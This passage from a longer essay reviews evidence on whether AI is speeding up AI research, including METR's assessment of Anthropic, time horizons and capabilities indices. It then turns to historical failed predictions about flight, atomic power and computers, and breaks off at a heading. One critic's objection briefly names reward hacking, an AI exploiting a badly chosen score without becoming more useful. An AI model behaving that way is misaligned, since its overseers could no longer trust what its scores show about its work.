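Estimates of the returns to research come mostly from research done by people. A more direct approach is to give AI systems research to do and judge the results. AI companies also record how much of their research AI does, and in November 2026 METR published an assessment based on Anthropic's records.

### Controlled tests

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished work, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both resulting papers.

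Two papers is a tiny sample. Agents that produced an acceptable paper half the time would fail both times a quarter of the time. The judges may also have been hard to please, since they already had their own answers. But they knew the questions better than anyone, and the agents' competent engineering didn't convince them.

A company can also run many agents on the same problem. If each has a 10% chance of solving it and they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65% with ten agents, 88% with 20 and 98.5% with 40. The first ten help far more than the last 20, which fits Naam's view that running models for longer brings steeply diminishing returns. Copies of one model also tend to miss the same things. If a problem needs an idea that the model never produces, no number of copies will solve it. The good answer also has to be picked out from the 40. A proof checker can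 do this easily for proofs, but Kirgis and colleagues' test needed experts.

A test at Anthropic favours the other side. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

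The result is good evidence that AI can do one part of AI research much better than a person could in a working day, though a team with a month might get much further. It also shows that at least 98% of the original running time was unnecessary. Companies have spent years speeding up the code that trains their largest models, so that code probably has much less waste to remove.

Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the stronger model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings, and reached 97% after a combined 800 hours. Their computing power cost about $18,000, or roughly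 $22 an hour. However, the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

Differences in scoring probably explain much of the gap between this result and that of Kirgis and colleagues. An agent that can measure its score after each experiment can keep what works and drop the rest, while an agent that has to write a convincing paper must judge for itself which results matter and which are mistakes.

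Anthropic has also tried to test this kind of judgement. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude model, which knew how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. If the judging model was fair, these results suggest that Claude's judgement is improving. They don't show that it is better than the researchers' judgement, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong.

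Measuring how much AI helps people has become harder. METR (2026) reports that AI tools made software developers take 19% longer on their tasks in early 2025 (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In a later experiment, METR paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who used several AI agents at once. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more by early 2026, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more.

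### Putting progress on one scale

A single test stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, so researchers combine many tests. METR's time horizon does this by measuring each task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it. METR's original study combined three sets of tasks, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. The easiest tasks took a person about a second, and the hardest were research problems on which most experts could make progress in eight hours. METR estimates how a model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The task length at which the model succeeds half the time is its 50% time horizon.

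By Anthropic's account, Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7's was an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6's was 12 hours. The horizon had been doubling every seven months, and now doubles about every four. Another year at that pace would bring it to 96 hours, or more than two working weeks. But METR is running out of tasks long enough to measure it, and could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours.

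A model with a 12-hour horizon can't simply replace a person for 12 hours, because it fails half of the test tasks of that length, and those tasks have clear goals, unlike much real work. Second Thoughts gives the older example of language models that beat people on a test of reading comprehension by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks.

A capabilities index is a single score for each model, combined from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI). The research institute Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. The method resembles one that examiners use to compare students who took different exams. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which reflects how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The model's expected score is

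1 / (1 + e^(−a(C−D)))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope a is 1, a model one unit above that scores 73%, and a model two units above scores 88%. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores.

The index becomes less precise as models approach a perfect score. A model four units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 98.2%, and one five units above scores 99.3%. A few badly written questions could hide that difference, so the newest models are the hardest to place on the index unless somebody keeps adding harder benchmarks.

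### What the companies record

In OpenAI's data, models working without help finished 86% of the research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. This is compatible with time horizons of 12 hours or more, because those require only a 50% success rate and are measured on benchmarks rather than real research. Even 86% is too low for a long project, because a model would have only a 22% chance of completing ten such steps if each depends on the last. The same model could still be very useful if a person corrects its mistakes.

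Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People still supervise the work that Claude leads.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation from Anthropic's data by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Todd's extrapolation has Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and possibly nearing full automation by the end of that year. That is possible, but the automated share of research can't rise above 100%, and the last tasks left for people may be the ones AI does worst, so the rise could slow well before then.

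Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, and the typical engineer there was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the increase still implies coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

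Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic didn't gain four years of progress, because it wouldn't have spent four years of a person's time on them.

Employees' estimates are higher still. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. By October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that they produced about 12 times as much, on average. METR considered the October answers very weak evidence, because they came from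 informal polls on Slack and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had similarly objected that a survey in Anthropic's February risk report had a small sample and questions that weren't detailed enough.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how AI affects a company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They also saw results for unreleased models, including three that Anthropic finished training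 between July and October.

METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

Whether AI progress appears to have sped up depends on which models researchers count. Epoch AI, for example, tests for a speedup using four versions of its data. One includes only models that beat every earlier model, and another includes the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. METR's estimate also changed a lot when METR varied its analysis.

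| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's figure, published with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's range across other ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 |

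Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's main estimate is higher than Anthropic's because it includes the newest unreleased models. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which could make comparisons with them misleading. The lowest estimate, 1.1, would mean that Anthropic had barely sped up.

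METR also lists reasons the true acceleration might be smaller. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and the benchmarks are increasingly saturated. They also measure well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR doesn't know whether Anthropic's models are improving equally fast at messier work. But METR might be underestimating the acceleration if AI is about to automate more of the research.

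METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If that share is right and Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, AI contributes about 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. If the true acceleration is 1.4, AI contributes only about 0.32. Nearly all of AI's contribution comes from AI that assists people, though researchers told METR that they saw signs of larger contributions from AI working alone.

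METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This counts against the view that a shortage is about to stop AI research, and METR had better data on the question than outside economists have had. But its view changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in the conclusion. A shortage could also slow progress without preventing it.

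### The missing evidence

The public can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. Brinsa (2026) complains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public got the conclusion without the evidence.

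Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. Thezvi infers METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be true, but METR says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and its own researchers are unsure how to put it together.

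METR's independence is another concern. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome signs of rapid progress. None of this shows the estimate is wrong, but it makes the missing evidence more important.

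Anthropic's own statements had been more cautious. Its public risk report in August described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so the public statement sounded more reassuring than the evidence warranted.

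In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thinks they had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. After METR published the review, McCandlish said that many of its findings matched his own views, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He also said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis within weeks.

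Thezvi points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. This makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased its findings.

### Why twice as fast may not be enough

METR's findings are strong evidence against the claim that AI can't speed up AI research. For that claim to hold, other causes, such as new staff, better human ideas or an unusually slow earlier period, would have to explain the whole acceleration. They may explain part of it, but METR looked for them with access to internal data and still thought AI was the main cause.

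A self-sustaining loop also requires each improvement to increase research effort by a larger factor than the difficulty of the next one rises, which is the condition for acceleration in the growth equation. Two companies could have the same record, both having doubled their pace with the help of AI, and still differ on this condition. Suppose the next improvement is 1.5 times as hard as the last. If the latest model doubles the amount of useful research at the first company, its pace rises by a third. If the latest model adds only 20% at the second, its pace falls by a fifth.

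METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not growth itself. Anthropic's recent progress therefore doesn't show how quickly its models would improve if the company stopped adding chips, as they would have to in a software-only explosion.

The employees' estimates, though unreliable, give a rough idea of how weak the link might be. If people at Anthropic really produced 12 times as much as they would without AI, but the company's pace had only doubled, each doubling of individual output would have made progress about 20% faster. Even if they produced only four times as much, the figure would be under 60%. METR's result is therefore compatible with Naam's estimate that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. It is also compatible with a loop that is getting stronger quickly.

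### Patel's argument from mathematics

Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. He compares AI research with mathematics because AI can check its answers in both. He answered some of his critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026).

One reader, who said he used AI at work every day, had seen nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel agreed that today's models are worse than people at almost everything. He said GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit his videos. However, he argued that an AI good only at AI research could still produce models better at everything else. He imagines such systems making as much progress in one year as AI made in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. That would be a much larger acceleration than METR found.

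A second critic, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part is deciding what to measure. An AI that improves a badly chosen score may learn to exploit the score without becoming more useful, and turning a vague goal into a good measure takes a lot of work. Patel replied that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it didn't see in training, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity.

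He added that better learning methods usually help with many tasks. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, but it also generates text and images well. They first developed reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, on school mathematics and simple coding, and these models are now useful in many other fields.

These are good replies to the claim that nobody can measure progress in AI research, but some of the measures require a lot of computation. To run the test with old texts, researchers would first have to train an entire model on them, whereas a computer can often check a mathematical proof in minutes. Better text prediction takes less computation to measure, but it doesn't show whether a model can choose a good research question, which people still seem to do better. The comparison with mathematics is therefore stronger for work such as speeding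 up code than for designing a new kind of model.

Wu also doubted that AI could supply the data it needs. Patel answered with a study that he paid for and carried out with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. They compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs. Most of the improvement in data came from better ways to filter text and generate new text. Machine learning researchers can do this work without being experts in anything else, so AI systems that are good at machine learning might do it too.

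This weakens Reed's argument that a shortage of data would delay an intelligence explosion, but only for pretraining. Reed is mainly concerned with skills that nobody has written down, and no filter can find those in a collection of text. The study also used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing power, perhaps as much as $100,000, to answer one question about data, and experiments like this would still cost money if an automated researcher ran them.

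## Failed predictions about flight, atomic energy and space travel

People who take the singularity seriously often remind sceptics that eminent scientists once dismissed aeroplanes and atomic power. Ord does so in his book *The Precipice* (2020), and Yudkowsky in his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Ord thinks a confident dismissal by an eminent scientist is a reason to doubt a technology, but that such scientists' track record isn't good enough for us to bet our lives on it. Michael Aird, in *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020), checked the stories that both writers tell and found them less clear-cut than they seem.

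### Newcomb and the weight of a flying machine

Wilbur Wright testified in 1909 that people had treated human flight as "the standard of impossibility", according to Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers*. Simon Newcomb, a leading American astronomer, made the most detailed case against it. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (McClure's Magazine, September 1901), he declined to give a plain yes or no. He argued that a machine able to carry even one man would need "some new metal or some new force", and that even then it would carry only its owner.

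Newcomb went further in an essay that the Independent printed on 22 October 1903, two weeks after a flying machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River. In a version included in his book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), he wrote that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces could make a practical machine "by which men shall fly long distances through the air". He considered this as well proven as any physical fact could be. His claim was conditional, because he allowed that people might fly if somebody discovered a material a hundred times as strong as steel or a way to reverse gravity.

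Newcomb's main argument was about weight. If an inventor makes a flying machine twice as long, wide and thick, its weight rises eightfold but the area of its wings rises only fourfold, so each square foot of wing has to support twice as much. He therefore expected that a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer, and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He pointed out that most flying animals are tiny, and that even the condor, which weighs much less than a man, reportedly struggles to fly after a big meal.

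The geometry is correct, and the Wright brothers ran into the problem as boys, as they recalled in The Century in 1908. They built copies of a toy helicopter and found that the larger the copy, the less it flew.

But the geometry doesn't set a maximum size. The lift from a wing grows with the square of its speed, so the doubled machine can support itself by flying about 41% faster. If its drag stays in proportion to its weight, carrying eight times the weight at that speed takes about 11 times the power. Newcomb thought that doubling an engine's dimensions would give less than eight times the power. A larger machine therefore needs an engine that produces more power for its weight, or wings that produce more lift for their drag. Newcomb wrongly assumed that neither could improve enough without a revolutionary discovery.

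Newcomb also knew that the law applied only to machines of the same design. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that an inventor could avoid it by combining many small wings instead of enlarging one. Newcomb agreed, but asked how anyone would combine their forces. The Wrights' biplane was a partial answer, because its two thin wings, one above the other, gave plenty of area without the weight of a single large wing.

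By 1903 petrol engines had become fairly light. The Wrights' engine produced about 12 horsepower and weighed around 180 pounds. The Wrights had planned for eight horsepower and a total weight of 600 pounds. The extra power let them add 150 pounds, mostly to strengthen the aircraft.

Better engines were only part of the answer, though. The blog Early French Flight (2017) summarises a statement, apparently by the Wrights, that a lack of light motors had never prevented flight. According to the statement, a well-designed aeroplane could carry 30 kilograms per horsepower at the speed of a bird, so motors from fifty years earlier would have been good enough. That may overestimate the old motors, since one that weighed more than 30 kilograms per horsepower couldn't even have lifted itself. But Langley's machine crashed despite having a 52-horsepower engine, far more powerful than the Wrights',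 which supports the brothers' view that power wasn't enough.

Most of the Wright brothers' progress came from measurement. Their gliders of 1900 and 1901 produced much less lift than they had calculated from the standard tables of air pressure, so they built two testing machines and measured nearly fifty wing shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees. They used the results to design their wings and propellers. The propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Langley or the inventor Hiram Maxim had achieved. The brothers also learned to balance the aircraft by twisting its wings and moving its rudders.

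Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reprints another of Newcomb's objections from the Independent. An aeroplane stays up only because it is moving, so he couldn't see how the pilot could stop without falling "a dead mass". He imagined speeds of several hundred feet a second, based on a flat wing of 100 square feet. The Wrights' longest flight on 17 December 1903 covered 852 feet of ground in 59 seconds against a 20-mile-an-hour wind, or about 44 feet a second through the air. Their larger, curved wings let them fly slowly enough to land. In the autumn of 1902, a year before Newcomb's essay appeared, they had made nearly a thousand glides, each ending in a landing without an engine.

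According to *They Wouldn't Believe*, Americans were reluctant to accept reports of the Wrights' flights partly because Newcomb had explained why flight was impossible. The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908) reports that he still didn't share the public's belief in great practical progress, even after several people had flown. When Harry Atwood flew from St Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted Newcomb's "demonstration" against him. The flight was a fair test of his argument, since he had specified long distances.

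In his 1901 article, Newcomb warned against the reply "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible". He was wrong about aeroplanes but right that this is a bad inference. Accurate wing measurements could have revealed the weakness in his argument, which a list of earlier inventions couldn't have done.

### Three more doubters

The New York Times published its editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* on 9 October 1903, two days after Langley's first crash. The writer supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and that one with no wings might need ten thousand. From this, the writer concluded that mathematicians and mechanics might need one million to ten million years to produce a real flying machine. The Wrights flew 69 days later, as EAA's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* (2019) notes.

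This prediction was about a date and was probably sarcastic. Its figures are the figures for birds multiplied by a thousand. The writer argued that a bird tries to fly and so helps its own evolution, while a machine is passive matter. But engineers can keep what works and change what doesn't within days, whereas evolution takes generations.

On 10 December, after Langley's second crash, the Times urged him to stop wasting his time and money, according to Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011). The Times was judging the usefulness of his work, and its judgement may have been reasonable, since both his attempts had failed.

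Wilbur Wright's prediction exists in several versions. Aviation Quotations gives the best-known one, from a speech to the Aéro-Club de France on 5 November 1908, in which Wilbur admitted that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that men wouldn't fly for fifty years. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes a written account in which he recalled predicting that people would fly some day, but not in the brothers' lifetime. Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years, and the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission repeats that version.

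Aird suggests that Wilbur may have invented the story, misremembered it or just been venting his frustration. It seems unlikely that he invented it, because the brothers' article in The Century also describes the experiments of 1901 as "far from encouraging" and explains why. Their glider had fallen far short of its calculated lift, and they didn't yet know how bad the published tables were. Wilbur was probably pessimistic, though nobody can recover the number he used. In every version he was talking to his brother about when people would fly, not publishing a considered forecast.

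The physicist Lord Kelvin supposedly said in 1895 that "heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible". Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* repeats the quotation without a source. Mr. Miskatonic complained in *The Wright Flyer*, an internet forum thread, that only one of Kelvin's supposed remarks about flight came with a source.

In an 1896 letter to Baden Baden-Powell, Lord Kelvin wrote that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning", as quoted by Quotewise. Baden-Powell was an army officer who had risen 300 feet under a train of kites and, according to the University of Houston, was rebuilding the Aeronautical Society. Kelvin was wrong, but he was expressing disbelief and offered no argument that anyone could check.

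Ord refers to a "staggering" list of eminent scientists who doubted flight, and Yudkowsky links to such a list. Aird looked up its first and last quotations. He found support for the first, but for the last he found only inspirational web pages without a source. Two quotations are too few to judge the whole list, but Kelvin's sentence shows that even the most famous entries need checking.

### Rutherford's moonshine

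Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science on 11 September 1933. The next day The Times of London reported his view that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He reasoned that protons fired at atoms might sometimes release much more energy than they carried, but that on average nobody could expect to gain energy this way. The Times printed this reasoning too, but most retellings leave it out.

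He was right about this method, which no power station has ever used. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Rutherford's laboratory, split lithium nuclei with fast protons. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (a tiny unit of energy), while the proton that caused it carried less than one million. But nearly every proton missed, because a nucleus is extremely small and its positive charge repels protons. If each proton carries 500,000 electronvolts and one in a hundred million splits a nucleus, the machine uses 50 trillion electronvolts for every 17 million released, or about three million times as much energy as it produces.

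Rutherford's mistake was to assume that every way of transforming atoms would, like this method, need a new particle from a machine for each reaction. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then living in London, read about the speech and was annoyed. He realised that neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in Rutherford's own laboratory the year before, have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If a neutron could split a nucleus in a way that released two more neutrons, those could split two more nuclei, and so on, without a machine supplying more particles. After 80 rounds of doubling there would be about 10²⁴ reactions, roughly one for every atom in half a kilogram of uranium.

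Ord writes that Szilard had this idea "the very next morning", but acknowledges in a footnote that historians dispute the timing and how much of the problem Szilard had solved. Szilard didn't yet know of any element that would work. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann did not find evidence that uranium splits until the end of 1938, so Rutherford lacked a crucial fact when he spoke.

Aird thinks the case is less striking than it sounds, because Rutherford's dismissal provoked the discovery that refuted it. A commenter replied that this makes technology look even harder to predict, since Rutherford could hardly have expected his speech to have that effect. The commenter seems to be right. Aird's more serious doubt concerns Jenkins's 2011 suggestion, mentioned by Ord, that Rutherford may have been hiding his fear of an atomic weapon. If so, the case is a reason to be wary of what experts say in public,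 but little evidence of how well they can predict.

### Fermi's ten per cent

In 1939, after the discovery that uranium atoms can split, the physicist Enrico Fermi told Leo Szilard that a chain reaction was only a "remote possibility". Another physicist, Isidor Rabi, asked what he meant, and Fermi answered "ten percent". Rabi objected that a ten percent chance isn't remote if we may die of it, and compared it to a doctor telling a pneumonia patient the risk of death. The story comes from Szilard's recollections, published after his death. Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first nuclear reactor on 2 December 1942.

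Ord and Yudkowsky count Fermi's 10% estimate for a chain reaction among the failures. Aird replies that Fermi may have been well calibrated, meaning that the things he called 10% likely happened about 10% of the time. The chain reaction could have been one of those times, and nobody can tell without a larger, unbiased sample of his predictions. A commenter objected that Fermi still thought a chain reaction was probably impossible, which shows how much he didn't know. That is true, but Fermi acknowledged that uncertainty by giving it a 10% chance.

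Fermi wasn't claiming impossibility, and the clearest failure was in communication. He used "remote possibility" to mean 10%, but most people would take it to mean far less. The same problem arises when AI researchers call an intelligence explosion unlikely without giving a number, since one may mean a 10% chance and another may mean one in a million.

Yudkowsky also points out that most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. Aird answers that wartime secrecy explains much of this. Harry Truman didn't hear about the American project until he became president, and most people who worked on it didn't know its purpose. Yet Soviet leaders knew about both the American and the German efforts. The public's surprise is therefore not evidence that informed experts had judged the bomb impossible.

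### Rockets and the Moon

The American physicist Robert Goddard suggested in a paper for the Smithsonian that a rocket could reach the Moon. On 13 January 1920 a New York Times editorial writer replied that a rocket would have nothing to push against in empty space, and that Goddard seemed to lack "the knowledge ladled out daily in high schools". This was the strongest kind of impossibility claim because it appealed to a law of nature.

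The writer had misunderstood the law. A rocket moves forward because it throws gas backward, and air only hinders it. Goddard had already reported in the same paper that small charges he fired in a near-vacuum worked better than in air. The Times printed a correction on 17 July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 left for the Moon.

In 1926 the chemist A. W. Bickerton, who had taught Rutherford in New Zealand, gave a more careful argument that using an explosive to escape the Earth was basically impossible. An object has to travel at about seven miles a second to escape, and at that speed each gram has about 15,180 calories of kinetic energy. A gram of nitroglycerine, which he called our most violent explosive, releases less than 1,500. Bickerton concluded that an explosive couldn't lift even itself away from the Earth, let alone a passenger.

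The numbers are right, and even a better fuel, hydrogen burned with oxygen, releases only about 3,200 calories per gram. But the fuel doesn't have to escape with the cargo. A rocket burns most of it early and leaves the exhaust behind, so many grams of fuel can supply the energy for one gram of cargo.

According to the rocket equation, a rocket whose exhaust leaves at speed u must start with e^(v/u) times its final mass to gain speed v. Nitroglycerine that turned all its energy into motion would produce exhaust at about 2.2 miles a second. For a speed of seven miles a second the ratio is about 24, so 23 kilograms of Bickerton's own explosive could in principle send one kilogram away from the Earth. Air resistance, gravity and imperfect engines make the real ratio worse, which engineers partly offset by dropping empty tanks on the way up. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published the equation in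 1903, so Bickerton could have found his mistake in the literature.

The astronomer Richard Woolley instead questioned the cost and usefulness of space travel. When he arrived in Britain in January 1956 to become Astronomer Royal, Time magazine reported that he had called it "utter bilge". He said that nobody would ever put up enough money for it, and that astronomers would learn more if the same amount were spent on better telescopes. He was right that going to the Moon would be extremely expensive, since the Apollo programme cost about $25 billion. But he was wrong that no government would pay, and the Soviet Union launched the first satellite less than two years later. It is still reasonable to ask whether telescopes would have taught astronomers more.

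Lee de Forest, who had invented an early electronic amplifier, predicted in an Associated Press story of February 1957 that people would never travel to the Moon and back "regardless of all future advances". Two people walked on the Moon twelve years later. The quoted passage contains no calculation or physical law to support his prediction.

### Clarke's two kinds of failure

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke discussed several of these cases in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) and divided such mistakes into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, people have all the relevant facts but can't accept the conclusion they support. In a failure of imagination, people reason correctly from the known facts but don't allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered.

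| Prediction | What it claimed | Clarke's category |
|---|---|---|
| Kelvin, 1896 | No faith in aeroplanes | Unclear, since he gave no reason |
| Wilbur Wright, 1901 | A date, decades away or more | Mostly nerve |
| Newcomb, 1903 | Impossible with known means | Mostly nerve |
| New York Times, 1903 | A date, at least a million years away | Neither, a poor analogy |
| New York Times, 1920 | Impossible by a law of physics | Neither, a mistake about the law |
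| Bickerton, 1926 | Impossible for lack of energy | Nerve |
| Rutherford, 1933 | Impossible as a source of power | Imagination |
| Fermi, 1939 | A 10% chance | Neither |
| Woolley, 1956 | Too expensive and not useful | Neither, a misjudgement of politics |
| De Forest, 1957 | Impossible whatever else improves | Nerve |

Only half of the ten predictions are claims of impossibility, and Clarke's categories fit some of those better than others. Clarke treated Newcomb's prediction as a failure of nerve, which implies that Newcomb had all the relevant facts. He didn't, because the Wrights had to correct the published data on air pressure before they could fly. Newcomb didn't lack imagination in the usual sense either, since he was willing to consider antigravity, but he failed to see how far ordinary engineering could go.

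Newcomb, Rutherford and Bickerton started from correct physics and applied it too widely. Newcomb's law applied only to enlarged copies of one design, Rutherford's energy balance only to protons accelerated by a machine, and Bickerton's only to fuel that travels with its cargo. Some arguments against an intelligence explosion have the same structure. Rice's theorem, for example, rules out a perfect test for improvements, but a self-improving AI may need only a useful one. Critics of such arguments should therefore check first whether the theorem limits what the machine can do.

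Clarke's distinction also affects how much such checking can achieve. A careful reader in 1926 could have used the rocket equation to find Bickerton's error, but rechecking Rutherford's arithmetic in 1933 could not have revealed that uranium splits. An argument against an intelligence explosion might likewise be sound given everything known today and fail because of a later discovery. So might an argument for one, if researchers discover a new obstacle.

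Clarke's more famous lesson, now known as his first law, is that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he calls something possible and very probably wrong when he calls it impossible. The ages of Newcomb (68), Rutherford (62), de Forest (83) and Bickerton (84) when they made their predictions fit the law. But people remember these four because they were wrong, so their ages can't show how often elderly scientists are wrong about impossibility. Wilbur Wright was 34 when he despaired of flying in his lifetime, while Langley, who was a few months older than Newcomb, never stopped believing that people would fly.

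## Failed and misquoted predictions about computers, the internet and AI

Most of the best-known wrong predictions about computers were about how many people would want one, not whether anyone could build one. Some of the people credited with these predictions probably never made them. Sceptics of AI have made stronger claims, and several of those also failed, but usually for different reasons.

### Five computers

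Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for "maybe five computers". Fred Shapiro, the editor of the Yale Book of Quotations, reported in *Our Daily Bleg* that the earliest record of the quote he had found was in a 1981 book of mistaken predictions. Kevin Maney, who wrote a book about Watson, doubts that Watson said it. Bott (2005) reports in *a fine job of debunking bogus quotes* that Maney checked about half a dozen such sayings from the technology industry and found only one to be genuine.

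IBM traces the story to a stockholders' meeting on 28 April 1953, where Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., described a sales trip for a single model, the IBM 701, a scientific computer that rented for $12,000 to $18,000 a month. IBM's staff had visited about 20 organisations expecting five orders, and got 18. If the famous saying comes from this speech, it reverses his point, which was how far IBM had underestimated demand. According to History of Computer Communications' *The Entrance of IBM*, IBM later had to double the planned rent to cover its costs, and customers still paid, to Watson Jr.'s amazement.

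The elder Watson did misjudge what his customers would buy, though. His son recalled that he initially expected computers to have no effect on IBM's business, because he thought punched-card machines and giant computers belonged in "totally separate realms".

### A few machines for the whole country

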